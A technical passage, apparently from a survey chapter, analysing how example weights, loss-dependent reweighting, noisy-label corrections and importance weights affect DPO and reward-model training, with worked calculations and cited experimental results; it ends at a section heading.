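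DPO's regularization toward π_ref doesn't stop the margins from growing, because the loss has no separate term that rises as the policy moves away from π_ref. β only multiplies h, so it can't prevent the unbounded growth that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues described. β does affect how far the policy must move to reach a given margin. A margin of 5 requires a log-ratio gap of 50 at β = 0.1 and a gap of 5 at β = 1.

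### The experiments on image and text classifiers

Byrd and Lipton ran the classic experiments in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018). They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the share of test images that the network labelled as dogs followed the weights. After 1,000 epochs, or passes over the data, that share had no clear relation to the weights. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% agreement between runs that differed only in their random starting point.

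They repeated the experiment with BERT, an early language model, which they fine-tuned to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. The effect of the weights faded again, but under the most extreme weights the predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle. Developers typically fine-tuned BERT for only three or four epochs, and at that point the weights still had an effect. Of the classic experiments, this one is the closest to preference training.

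The weights still had some effect after 1,000 epochs in a residual network with batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers. The effect disappeared when Byrd and Lipton removed the normalization, but they could not explain the mechanism.

### What brings the effect back

Contradictory labels on the same pair give the logistic loss a finite minimum. If response A wins three labels and B wins one, the fitted DPO margin is log 3 ≈ 1.10. A weight of 4 on the dissenting label changes the margin to log(3/4) ≈ −0.29, which reverses the preference. The same weight changes IPO's optimal gap at β = 0.1 from 2.5 to −0.71. A weight shared by all four labels doesn't change either result if the policy can fit each pair separately. Xu and colleagues prove that, for linear models, the weights determine the solution on the part of the data that no parameters can separate but don't affect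 the direction on the separable part.

Disagreement spread over different pairs may not be enough for weights to have much effect. Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels in each class and found that the weights still had little effect, because the network could memorize each flipped image. The same applies to a preference dataset in which two annotators disagree about similar prompts, if the policy can tell the prompts apart.

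Regularization preserves the effect of the weights if it is strong enough to prevent a close fit. In the DPO example with weights of 10 and 1, adding a penalty of (μ/2)(m₁² + m₂²) stops the margins at 3.36 and 1.63 when μ = 0.1, a ratio of 2.1. When μ = 0.001, they stop at 7.23 and 5.25, a ratio of 1.4. Zhai and colleagues prove a related result for wide networks. They show that a regularized, weighted model that still fits the training data closely makes nearly the same predictions as an unweighted one. For the logistic loss, this holds at least where the max-margin model is confident. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, an L2 penalty, which punishes large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton found the dependence on L2 awkward because a developer would have to tune the penalty to get the intended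 weighting.

Wang and colleagues changed the loss instead. The logistic loss falls exponentially at large margins, so a weight adds only a constant to the margin. If the loss falls like 1/m, where m is the margin, the two margins in the example settle in the ratio of the cube roots of their weights, so a weight of 10 keeps the first margin 2.15 times as large as the second however long training lasts. The cube root also explains why, for classes with an imbalance of τ to 1, their guarantee of low test error requires a weight of about τ³ on the minority, where standard importance weighting would use τ.

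They tested this on cats and dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs in the training set, and on CelebA, a set of face photographs that they classified by hair color. The cat and dog test set was balanced by class, and the CelebA test set was balanced by group. The figures are test accuracies averaged over ten runs.

| Loss | Training | Weights | Cats and dogs | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Past a perfect fit | None | 60.5% | 79.6% |
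| Logistic | Past a perfect fit | Importance weights | 57.8% | 79.3% |
| Logistic | Stopped early | Importance weights | 62.5% | 84.9% |
| Polynomial tail | Past a perfect fit | None | 56.4% | 78.5% |
| Polynomial tail | Past a perfect fit | Importance weights | 60.4% | 80.7% |
| Polynomial tail | Past a perfect fit | Importance weights raised to a power | 63.0% | 82.7% |

Early stopping helped the logistic loss about as much as the new tail did. But Wang and colleagues report no unweighted run with early stopping, so we can't tell from the table how much of the benefit came from the weights and how much from stopping. The new tail also has a drawback for preference data, because the loss is no longer the Bradley–Terry likelihood and its margins no longer estimate the log-odds of a preference.

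Removing examples, unlike giving them a small positive weight, changes which data the model has to fit. On CelebA, Wang and colleagues raised accuracy on the worst-off group from 43% to 72% by discarding examples from the larger groups, though with a standard error of almost 9 points. Importance weights left it at 43%. On cats and dogs, discarding examples did not improve on plain training.

### One or two epochs

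Preference training usually stops long before any of these limits. In the first steps of DPO, σ(−m) is close to one half for every pair, so in the two-pair example each margin grows in proportion to its weight. In a single pass, a pair with a weight of 0.1 gets one small update and is not trained on again. Every step also uses a pair that the model has not yet trained on, so it is a noisy gradient step on the population loss. The earlier results about bias and variance therefore describe single-pass training better than the max-margin limit does.

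In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four classes of digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network separated the two common classes from each other by step 40 but did not separate the two rare ones until step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it had separated all four classes by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model of this process, the weighted and unweighted versions end at the same point.

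For language models, Sasaki and Sato measured how DPO's built-in factor σ(−m) distributes training across 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They added up the factor for each pair over time and calculated what share of the total came from the top 10% of pairs. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct the share was 12% after one epoch, 42% after two and 52% after three; for Mistral-7B-Instruct it was 11%, 40% and 44%. An explicit weight therefore largely determines how much a pair contributes in the first epoch. From the second epoch on, the contribution also depends on the built-in factor, which has become very uneven. An epoch is short with only 1,000 pairs, so this change may come at a different point in a larger dataset.

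Sasaki and Sato did not vary the weights. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) did, in language-model fine-tuning more generally, and found that adding weights computed from raw gradients made results worse, while weights that accounted for the optimizer's rescaling improved them. Neither work tracks how the effect of different pair weights changes from epoch to epoch in preference training, so the expectation that it fades there rests on the theory and on results from the older classifiers.

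The effect of weights may never fade in some preference models because they can't fit every pair. A reward model with only its last layer trainable has perhaps a few thousand free parameters and may have to fit 60,000 pairs, so it will usually have to compromise between them. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies weights in last-layer training because they still affect the solution there.

When the whole network is trainable and the run is short, a weight's effect also depends on the learning rate and the stopping point. A weighted run that beats an unweighted one after one epoch may only have learned the useful pairs sooner. A developer can check this by training the unweighted model for longer. The average weight should also be 1, because otherwise weighting changes the overall step size too. Wang and colleagues set this average over the full training set, because setting it within each batch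 can destabilize training when a batch contains no examples from one of the groups. Zhai and colleagues cite benchmark studies in which reweighting methods did not significantly improve on ordinary training, even with early stopping.

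## Weights for hard pairs and for doubtful labels

Even without explicit weights, DPO gives pairs unequal influence. For a pair with margin m = βh_θ, the loss ℓ = −log σ(m) has slope −σ(−m), so the DPO gradient contains the factor σ(−m). This factor is the probability of the opposite label under the implicit reward, and it falls from 0.88 at a margin of −2 to 0.50 at 0, 0.12 at 2 and 0.02 at 4. An explicit weight only multiplies this factor, so a pair at a margin of 2 would need 7.4 times the weight of a pair at −2 to have the same total factor.

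The pairs that the policy ranks wrongly therefore already count most, whatever the reason for the error. A comparison may be hard, for example because two mathematical answers differ in a single step, or its label may be wrong. Suppose labels flip with probability ε and the policy's margins are accurate. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given label is flipped are then

ε / (1 − ε) · e^(−m).

With ε = 0.1, the chance that a label is flipped is 1.5% at a margin of 2, 10% at 0, 45% at −2 and 86% at −4. So even with an accurate model, a label at a margin of −2 is slightly more likely to reflect a real but unlikely preference than an error. At the start of DPO every margin is 0, so the loss contains no information about which labels are wrong.

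Correct labels that favor the less popular response also keep the margins at the right size. If raters prefer response A to B 88% of the time and the fitted margin is 2, the gradient is scaled by 0.12 for each label favoring A and by 0.88 for each of the rarer labels favoring B, so their total effects on the margin cancel. A weight that depends on the loss disturbs this balance.

### Raising or lowering the weight of high-loss pairs

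Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, raise the weight of high-loss pairs. Their method, KLDPO, minimizes the loss under the worst data distribution within a set KL divergence of the training data. That distribution gives each pair a weight

w ∝ exp(ℓ / τ) = p^(−1/τ),

where p = σ(m) is the policy's probability for the observed label. A smaller τ makes the weights more uneven.

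Dr. DPO, which Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) introduce in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, does the opposite. Its loss is −β′ log E[exp(−ℓ / β′)], and the weight in its gradient is

w ∝ exp(−ℓ / β′) = p^(1/β′).

Wu and colleagues also describe their method as optimizing against a worst case, but they maximize the log-likelihood over nearby distributions, which selects the most favorable one. In their example, two pairs have log-likelihoods of −0.1 and −1.0. With β′ = 0.1, the weights are about 2 and 0, so the badly fitted pair contributes almost nothing to the loss.

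Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, also reduce the influence of misranked pairs. Their loss is −p^γ log p, and differentiating it gives a total factor of

(1 − p) p^γ (1 + γ log p).

The FocalPO paper describes this factor as largest for margins near zero. With the paper's setting of γ = 0.05, however, the formula peaks at a margin of about −2.2, so FocalPO only slightly reduces the influence of misranked pairs. The table compares the total factor under each method. The KLDPO and Dr. DPO rows are scaled so that w = 1 at a margin of 0.

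| Method | m = −4 | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 27.30 | 3.69 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| FocalPO, γ = 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The methods make different assumptions about where high loss comes from. KLDPO assumes it comes from preferences that are genuine but rare in the training data, and that may be more common among future users. Dr. DPO assumes it comes from wrong labels. FocalPO is based on the finding in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that DPO seldom corrects pairs that the model initially ranks wrongly, so training on them may not help even if their labels are right.

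Because these weights depend on which response won, they change the optimum even if the policy can express the true preferences. Suppose A beats B with probability q, and the policy can set each margin freely. Setting the average gradient to zero gives a fitted margin of

- τ / (1 + τ) · log(q / (1 − q)) for KLDPO,
- β′ / (β′ − 1) · log(q / (1 − q)) for Dr. DPO with β′ > 1.

KLDPO with τ = 1 halves every margin, and Dr. DPO with β′ = 2 doubles it. At Dr. DPO's default of β′ = 1, the margin has no finite optimum, and even a 51% majority pushes it up without limit. Both methods keep the order of the two responses in this simple case, but a policy that cannot fit every pair at once may order them differently.

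Xu, Vemuri and colleagues tested KLDPO under a shift in preferences by training GPT-2 on labels that mostly rewarded fearful text, then evaluating it on mixtures that increasingly rewarded anger. DPO did best near the training mixture and its performance dropped sharply further away, while KLDPO's stayed stable. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs labelled by a reward model. With τ = 0.005, KLDPO outscored DPO on an instruction-following benchmark (0.72 to 0.62) and on mathematics (0.24 to 0.03), but scored lower on multistep reasoning (0.34 to 0.44).

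These benchmark gains may have little to do with hard pairs. At τ = 0.005, a difference in loss of 0.01 changes the relative weight by a factor of 7.4, and the formula above shrinks the optimal margins about 200-fold. KLDPO may have done better partly because it moved the model less. The main results don't include scores for the model before preference training, which would help to settle this. KLDPO also has a weaker statistical guarantee. The bound on its parameter error falls as n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for DPO, so halving it takes 16 times the data instead of four. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis would improve the rate.

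To test Dr. DPO, Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's HH dataset of about 170,000 dialogues, with up to 40% of the labels flipped at random. Without added flips, Dr. DPO ranked 66.2% of test pairs correctly and DPO 63.6%. With 40% of labels flipped, Dr. DPO ranked 58.8% correctly and DPO 55.2%. GPT-4 also compared the models' answers with the chosen responses in the dataset. With 40% flipped, Dr. DPO won 61.7% of these comparisons and DPO 49.0%. But Dr. DPO's win rate was lower without added flips, at 56.7%. Wrong labels should not improve a model, so either the win rates are noisy or Dr. DPO's advantage comes partly from something other than ignoring bad labels.

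In Liu and colleagues' tests with Llama-3-Instruct-8B, FocalPO's gain over DPO was larger on AlpacaEval 2.0 than on Arena-Hard. On AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with reference answers, FocalPO's length-corrected win rate was 54.7% and DPO's was 48.2%. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder prompts, the rates were 34.6% and 33.1%. Liu and colleagues also tried a loss that emphasizes misranked pairs, −(1 − p) log p, and it did worse than DPO. This is some evidence against raising the weight of hard pairs on ordinary preference data, but that loss changes DPO's weighting much more than FocalPO does. At a margin of 2, it cuts DPO's factor by more than three quarters.

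### Correcting for a known flip rate

If labels flip at a constant rate, a developer can correct the loss without deciding which labels are wrong. Without a correction, a flip rate of ε = 0.2 makes ordinary DPO turn true margins of 1, 2 and 4 into 0.57, 0.99 and 1.32, even with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible policy. The margins stay in the same order, but larger ones shrink by a larger proportion, so changing β can't undo the distortion.

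Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, remove this bias with a loss called rDPO. Let ℓ be the loss with the label as given and ℓ′ the loss with the label swapped. The corrected loss is

ℓ_r = ((1 − ε) ℓ − ε ℓ′) / (1 − 2ε).

Let L be the loss under the true label and L′ the loss under the opposite one. The numerator is (1 − ε)L − εL′ with probability 1 − ε, and (1 − ε)L′ − εL with probability ε. In the average, the L′ terms cancel and the coefficient of L is (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, so dividing by 1 − 2ε gives L.

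For the logistic loss ℓ′ = ℓ + m, so the correction simplifies to

ℓ_r = ℓ − ε m / (1 − 2ε).

The factor in the gradient rises from σ(−m) to σ(−m) + ε / (1 − 2ε), which adds 0.33 at ε = 0.2 and 2 at ε = 0.4. Every pair gets the same increase, including the flipped ones. The correction works because correct labels outnumber flipped ones and both update the same parameters.

An older method, conservative DPO (cDPO), uses the sum (1 − ε)ℓ + εℓ′ instead of the difference. This subtracts ε from the factor and shrinks the margins a second time, so true margins of 1, 2 and 4 become 0.34, 0.56 and 0.72.

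Removing the bias increases the variance. According to Chowdhury and colleagues' bound, rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO would need with clean labels, or 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4. Swapping a pair's label changes its gradient 1/(1 − 2ε) times as much in rDPO as in DPO, and the variance grows with the square of that factor. For one freely fitted comparison, the variance is exactly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times that of DPO with clean labels if raters are evenly split. If 88% of them prefer the same response, the variance at ε = 0.2 is 5.2 times as high as with clean labels, because the flips also make the observed labels less predictable.

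With little data, the correction can therefore increase the error. For a true margin of 2 and ε = 0.2, the uncorrected estimate is too low by about 1, but its variance is a tenth of the corrected estimate's. In the large-sample approximation, rDPO has the lower mean squared error only with more than about 44 labels on that comparison. A language model shares information between similar comparisons, so it may need fewer than 44 labels on each one.

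rDPO also has a problem when the policy can fit every pair separately. Its loss falls without limit as the margin grows, and the push never drops below ε / (1 − 2ε). Such a policy would drive up the margins of flipped pairs too, and faster than DPO would. cDPO stops at a margin of log((1 − ε) / ε), or 1.39 at ε = 0.2.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction by training GPT-2-large on 10,000 pairs to write positive film reviews, with 40% of the labels flipped. After 1,000 steps, the mean reward was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. DPO trained on clean labels also reached 0.99. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by cross-validation, since the developer doesn't know it in practice.

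A constant rate is also a strong assumption, since annotators probably make more mistakes on long or confusing answers. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip probability for each pair from the lengths of the responses, their probabilities under the policy and their implicit rewards. Their method, FA-DPO, maximizes the likelihood of the noisy label, (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), which multiplies DPO's factor by

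(1 − 2ε)p / ((1 − 2ε)p + ε).

With ε = 0.2, the total factor is 0.30 at a margin of 0, 0.23 at −2 and 0.05 at −4. It is zero at every margin when ε = 0.5, and for larger ε the gradient reverses and trains the policy toward the opposite label. FA-DPO estimates the flip probabilities from the same labels it uses to train the policy, which is risky. If its model of flips is wrong, it can treat a real but unusual preference as an error.

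### Adding other evidence about a pair

Loss alone can't separate a hard pair from a mislabelled one, so some methods use a second signal. Uni-DPO, from Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uni-DPO*, multiplies a quality weight by a performance weight. The quality weight is σ(η(S⁺ − S⁻)), where S⁺ and S⁻ are scores for the two responses from people, a stronger model or a reward model, and η sets the scale. The performance weight is

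(1 − σ(m̄ − τ_ref))^γ,

where m̄ is β times the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token, and τ_ref is a fixed threshold. A pair gets a high weight if an outside judge sees a clear difference that the policy has not yet learned.

The outside score gap and the implicit reward margin are nearly unrelated, with a correlation below 0.1. Using only the quality weight led to overfitting, with the evaluation loss falling and then rising. Using DPO's ordinary margin in the performance weight made training unstable, so Peng and colleagues introduced the length adjustment and the fixed threshold. If the chosen response has the higher score, the quality weight is always between 0.5 and 1, so it downweights doubtful pairs but never removes them.

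Llama-3-8B, trained on UltraFeedback from a base model, had a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 of 23.8% with Uni-DPO and 15.5% with DPO. Uni-DPO's win rate fell to 19.7% without the quality weight and 22.1% without the performance weight. Without length normalization it was 5.2%, so the lead over DPO isn't due to the weights alone. For the instruction-tuned version, Uni-DPO reached 47.2% and DPO 43.7%. Removing the quality weight gave 44.7%, removing the performance weight gave 44.2%, and removing length normalization hardly changed the win rate.

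Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, try to find the wrong labels themselves. Each pair has a reliability weight w between 0 and 1, and the probability of its observed label is

w p + (1 − w)(1 − p).

This weight enters the likelihood rather than multiplying the loss. At w = 1 the pair trains as in DPO, at w = 0.5 it has no effect, and at w = 0 its label is fully reversed. The algorithm, RW-DPO, starts with an ordinary DPO fit. It then divides the margins by a robust estimate of their spread, lowers w for pairs whose margins clearly contradict their labels, trains the policy with the new weights, and repeats. A penalty on −log w keeps w at exactly 1 for pairs whose margins agree with their labels or contradict them only mildly.

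Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how well any such method can detect flipped labels. If flipped and correct labels are equally likely beforehand, the best test based on one label has an error rate of 1 / (1 + e^|m|), even when the true margin m is known. The error rate is 12% at a margin of 2 and 1.8% at 4. Recovering every flip among n pairs requires margins that grow like log n, which is about 10 for 20,000 pairs.

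Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, with three random seeds at each flip rate. They used a reward model to compare each method's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained with DPO on the original labels, so a win rate of 50% means equal quality. They gave rDPO and cDPO the true flip rate. PLC-DPO, another recent method, mixes each pair's loss with the loss for the same pair with its labels swapped, in proportions that depend on the margin.

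| Method | No added flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO both do much better than rDPO, but finding the flipped labels doesn't seem to be the main reason. RW-DPO placed between 26% and 51% of its total correction on flipped pairs, depending on the flip rate. PLC-DPO spread its correction evenly, so flipped pairs received no more of it than they would by chance, yet its win rates were almost the same. RW-DPO also lowered the weight of only about 30% of the flipped pairs, along with 11% to 13% of the correctly labelled ones. Some of the benefit may come from limiting how strongly the policy fits any pair whose label it contradicts.

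Timing matters for all methods that judge labels by the policy's own margins. Among the pairs RW-DPO flagged, the share with flipped labels rose from 17–42% after one epoch to 24–50% after two. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason. For labels flipped at a constant rate, its sufficient condition for down-weighting to help is that the flip rate exceeds the average of σ(−m). That average starts at 0.5, so the condition fails early in training at any flip rate below one half. It can hold later, once the policy separates most clean pairs and flipped labels contribute a growing share of the gradient.

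PORT itself gives weights to token positions instead of whole pairs, since a rejected answer may contain many good steps. It ranks all token probabilities in a batch and compares the chosen and rejected tokens at each position. If the rejected token has the higher percentile rank, that position gets a lower weight:

w_t = 1.5 exp(−0.3 (F⁻_t − F⁺_t)),

where F⁺_t and F⁻_t are the two ranks, from 0 to 1. The weights multiply the log-ratios inside the loss. They range from 1.11 to 2.02, so PORT increases every term, and equal weights of 1.5 would have the same effect as raising β by half. With 30% flipped labels on the AlpacaFarm dataset, Llama-2-7B won 67.6% of comparisons with PORT and 56.8% with DPO. A DPO run with the larger β would show how much of this comes from the differences between tokens.

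### Comparing weights with dropping pairs

Dropping doubtful pairs is the obvious baseline for a scheme that gives them less weight, but few of these papers include it. The main experiments on KLDPO, Dr. DPO, FocalPO, rDPO and Uni-DPO compare weighted losses with other losses, so they don't show whether a graded weight works better than dropping the same pairs.

Luo and colleagues compared RW-DPO with a form of logistic regression that discards suspicious pairs, but only in simulations. When labels were flipped at random, the relative error was 0.632 for ordinary DPO, 0.410 after discarding pairs and 0.381 for RW-DPO, so discarding achieved nearly 90% of RW-DPO's improvement. When the flips depended on a feature of the pairs, it achieved about three quarters. The language-model experiment did not test discarding, and RW-DPO identified flips much less reliably there.

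Zhu and colleagues compared PORT with two filtering methods, fDPO and SamS, on language models. On AlpacaFarm with 30% of labels flipped, the win rates for Llama-2-7B were 60.7% for fDPO, 64.8% for SamS, 62.1% for rDPO and 61.6% for Dr. DPO. On Qwen3-4B, SamS also beat every method that corrected or weighted whole pairs, and its 53.8% was about the same as PORT's 53.6%. On Anthropic's HH dataset with 40% of labels flipped, SamS scored 60.1%, behind Dr. DPO at 61.8% and PORT at 65.9%. Filtering can therefore match or beat weighting at moderate noise levels, depending on the filter. But the filters and the weights use different signals, so the results don't isolate the effect of dropping a pair. A cleaner experiment would use the same doubt score to weight pairs in one run and to choose which pairs to drop in another.

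### The same weights in a reward model

All the weights based on p also work for a reward model if m is the difference between its scores for the two responses. The gradient again contains σ(−m), and loss-dependent weights distort the margins in the same way. If a weight doubles all reward differences, the later policy step behaves as if β were half as large, and doubling β corrects for this. Random label flips compress large differences more than small ones, so changing β cannot restore the original rewards.

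In the film-review experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues also trained reward models on pairs with 40% flipped labels and then optimized the policy with PPO. The mean true reward was 0.78 with the ordinary reward loss, 0.87 with the conservative loss and 0.94 with the unbiased loss, compared with 0.99 for clean labels. The unbiased loss did best, as in DPO, but this time it didn't fully close the gap with clean labels. The conservative loss did better than the ordinary loss, although it had done worse in DPO. One small task isn't enough to show whether these differences between PPO and DPO are general.

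Reward models usually train for a single pass over the data, so a model can't have memorized a pair's label when it first reaches that pair. A high loss is therefore better evidence of a label error than it would be in a later epoch. Early in the pass, though, the model is too inaccurate for its loss to be a reliable sign of errors. A developer could instead train one reward model on part of the data, use it to score the remaining pairs, and weight them by their scores when training a new model. The scoring model would be more accurate than a model early in its pass and would not have memorized the labels it checks, but this method requires an extra training run.

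## Importance weights and how many examples they use up

An importance weight depends on which policy generated a response, not on how well the current policy fits a label. It adjusts data from one policy so that it can be used in place of data from another. It is the best weight for a misspecified model when data is unlimited, but with a finite dataset it can make the result so noisy that developers use a milder version, which brings back some of the bias that the full weight would remove.

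### The identity and its support condition

Let μ(y | x) be the probability of a response under the policy that wrote the data, and let f be any quantity that depends on the response, such as a loss or a gradient. Multiplying and dividing by μ gives

E_π[f] = Σ π_θ(y | x) f(y) = Σ μ(y | x) · w(y) · f(y) = E_μ[w f], with w(y) = π_θ(y | x) / μ(y | x).

Setting f = 1 shows that the average weight under μ is 1. For a preference pair, the weight is the product of the two responses' ratios.

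Dividing by μ is only possible if μ(y | x) is above zero for every response the policy can write, which is called the support condition. Ackermann and colleagues point out that language models meet this condition because their final softmax exponentiates scores to get token probabilities, which are therefore never exactly zero. Top-p sampling breaks the condition because it draws only from the most likely tokens, so the remaining tokens have a true probability of zero even though the softmax gives them a positive one.

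A sample can fail the condition even when the policy satisfies it. Suppose one response has a probability of one in a million under μ and one half under the current policy, while all the others keep their relative proportions. The first response then has a weight of 500,000 and the others have weights of about 0.5. In a sample of 60,000 responses, there is a 94% chance that the first response doesn't appear, which makes its estimated share zero. If it appears once, its estimated share is 500,000 / 60,000, or 833%. The estimates average out to the correct 50% over many samples, but each one is either zero or at least 833%.

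Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) observed a failure of this kind in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on responses from its initial policy, using weighted and clipped updates, and two of three runs collapsed. At the collapse, about 90% of the KL divergence from the initial policy came from tokens to which that policy gave a probability below 0.1%, compared with at most 14% before the collapse. The divergence measured on the old responses stayed normal because those responses hardly ever reached the points where the policy had changed.

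### Effective sample size

If n values are equally noisy and unrelated to their weights, the variance of their weighted average is Σw² / (Σw)² times the variance of one value. An equally weighted average of m values has 1/m times that variance. The two match when m is

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²,

the effective sample size. It is n when all weights are equal and close to 1 when one weight dominates. For large n and importance weights, the formula approaches n / E_μ[w²].

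To see how quickly it falls, suppose that log w is normally distributed under μ with variance v. The average weight must be 1, which forces the mean of log w to be −v/2. The KL divergence between the two policies, D, is then v/2 in both directions. A normal log-weight also gives

E_μ[w²] = exp(2 · (−v/2) + 2v) = e^v = e^(2D),

so the effective sample is a fraction e^(−2D) of the real one. At 2 nats per response (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), the fraction is e^(−4), or 1.8%. In a pair of independent responses the log-weights add up, so the divergence doubles to 4 nats and the fraction is e^(−8), or 0.034%. A dataset of 60,000 pairs then gives an estimate about as precise as 20 pairs from the current policy would.

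| KL per response | Fraction left for pairs | Effective pairs out of 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 67% | 40,200 |
| 0.5 nats | 13.5% | 8,120 |
| 1 nat | 1.8% | 1,100 |
| 2 nats | 0.034% | 20 |
| 3 nats | 0.0006% | Less than 1 |

A divergence of 2 nats is small for a long text. Over 200 tokens it is 0.01 nats per token, so a typical token's probability has changed by about 15%. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says response weights become so uneven because these token ratios, though each is close to 1, are multiplied together.

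The effective sample size of 20 is calculated over all the pairs that μ could produce. The same formula applied to a single dataset of 60,000 pairs will usually give more than 100. Half of E_μ[w²] comes from pairs with weights above 160,000, which make up only about one pair in 130 million. A developer will therefore almost never see the pairs that make the variance so large, and the effective sample size computed from the dataset will be too high.

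Some loss is unavoidable even when log-weights aren't normal. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound for replayed training data that doesn't assume normality, in which the effective sample size is at most n / e^D. For 60,000 pairs at 4 nats, that is at most 1,100. Real weights can also reduce the effective sample size more than the normal formula predicts. Li and colleagues measured the ratios of single tokens and found that the effective sample size fell below one half when the mean log-ratio was −0.15, whereas the normal formula predicts that this happens at −0.35. In medicine, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) reports importance weights for a treatment policy fitted to stroke patients' records. The 44,894 patients had an effective sample size of 93.6, and the largest weight was 9.8 × 10^14.

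### How much data a given divergence requires

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the required sample size grows roughly as e^D, where D is the KL divergence of the target policy from the source. A typical response from the target policy has a log-weight of about D, so it is about e^D times rarer under the source. A much smaller sample will probably contain few responses typical of the target policy.

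More exactly, if s is the typical spread of log w under the target policy, e^(D + O(s)) samples are enough and e^(D − O(s)) are too few. For pairs at 4 nats, e^D is 55 but s is 2.8, so the threshold is very imprecise. By this measure, 60,000 pairs are enough for a rough estimate, even though the variance is what 20 pairs would give. The two results are compatible because a few datasets that contain an enormous weight account for most of the variance, while the typical dataset has a smaller error.

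In one of their examples, the source is 100 flips of a fair coin and the target is 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, which gives a threshold of about 3,700 samples, while a calculation based on the variance gives 2.8 million. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, derives necessary sample sizes from both the KL divergence and the chi-square divergence, which is E_μ[w²] − 1. Both sample sizes become impractically large as the policy moves further from the source. At 10 nats per response, D for a pair is 20 nats and e^D is 485 million.

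Rare behavior takes even more data to measure. If a kind of response makes up 0.1% of the policy's output and otherwise has typical weights, the threshold for estimating its frequency to within a given percentage is 1,000 times higher. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates this version of the result and adds a necessary and sufficient condition.

Chatterjee and Diaconis also prove that the variance estimated from the sample can't reliably show whether the sample is large enough. They suggest dividing the largest weight by the sum of all weights and checking whether this share is, on average over repeated samples, below a threshold such as 1%. But they give a counterexample to this check, much like the one-in-a-million response above. Until that response appears, every weight is 0.5, so the largest share is tiny and the effective sample size is 100%.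 The only sign of a problem is that the average weight is 0.5 instead of 1.

For a trained model, the question is how far its weighted loss can be from its true loss under the current policy. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, answer it for losses between 0 and 1, such as the share of pairs that a reward model ranks wrongly. If no weight exceeds M, then for one fixed model, with probability at least 1 − δ,

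true loss ≤ weighted loss + 2M log(1/δ) / (3n) + √(2 E_μ[w²] log(1/δ) / n).

Since n / E_μ[w²] is the effective sample size, the last term is √(2 log(1/δ) / ESS). At δ = 0.05, it is 0.027 for 8,120 effective pairs and 0.55 for 20. With 20 effective pairs, a reward model with a weighted error rate of 10% could have a true error rate of 65%, even without the term for the largest weight. Choosing among many models adds a term for the size of the model family. Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form, so the error itself depends on E_μ[w²]. If the weights have no upper limit, as in the normal example, their simpler bound falls only as n^(−3/8), so halving it takes 6.3 times as much data instead of four times.

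The direction of the shift matters too. Cortes and colleagues trained a classifier on data from one mixture of two normal distributions, with the examples weighted toward another mixture. When the source's standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's, the classifier learned quickly. At 0.3 times, its error was still close to 50% with 5,000 examples, because a few extreme points received nearly all the weight. For single normal distributions, E_μ[w²] is finite only if the source's standard deviation is more than 0.71 times the target's. This suggests that responses from a varied policy are easier to reweight toward a narrow one than the other way around.

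### Ways to make the weights less uneven

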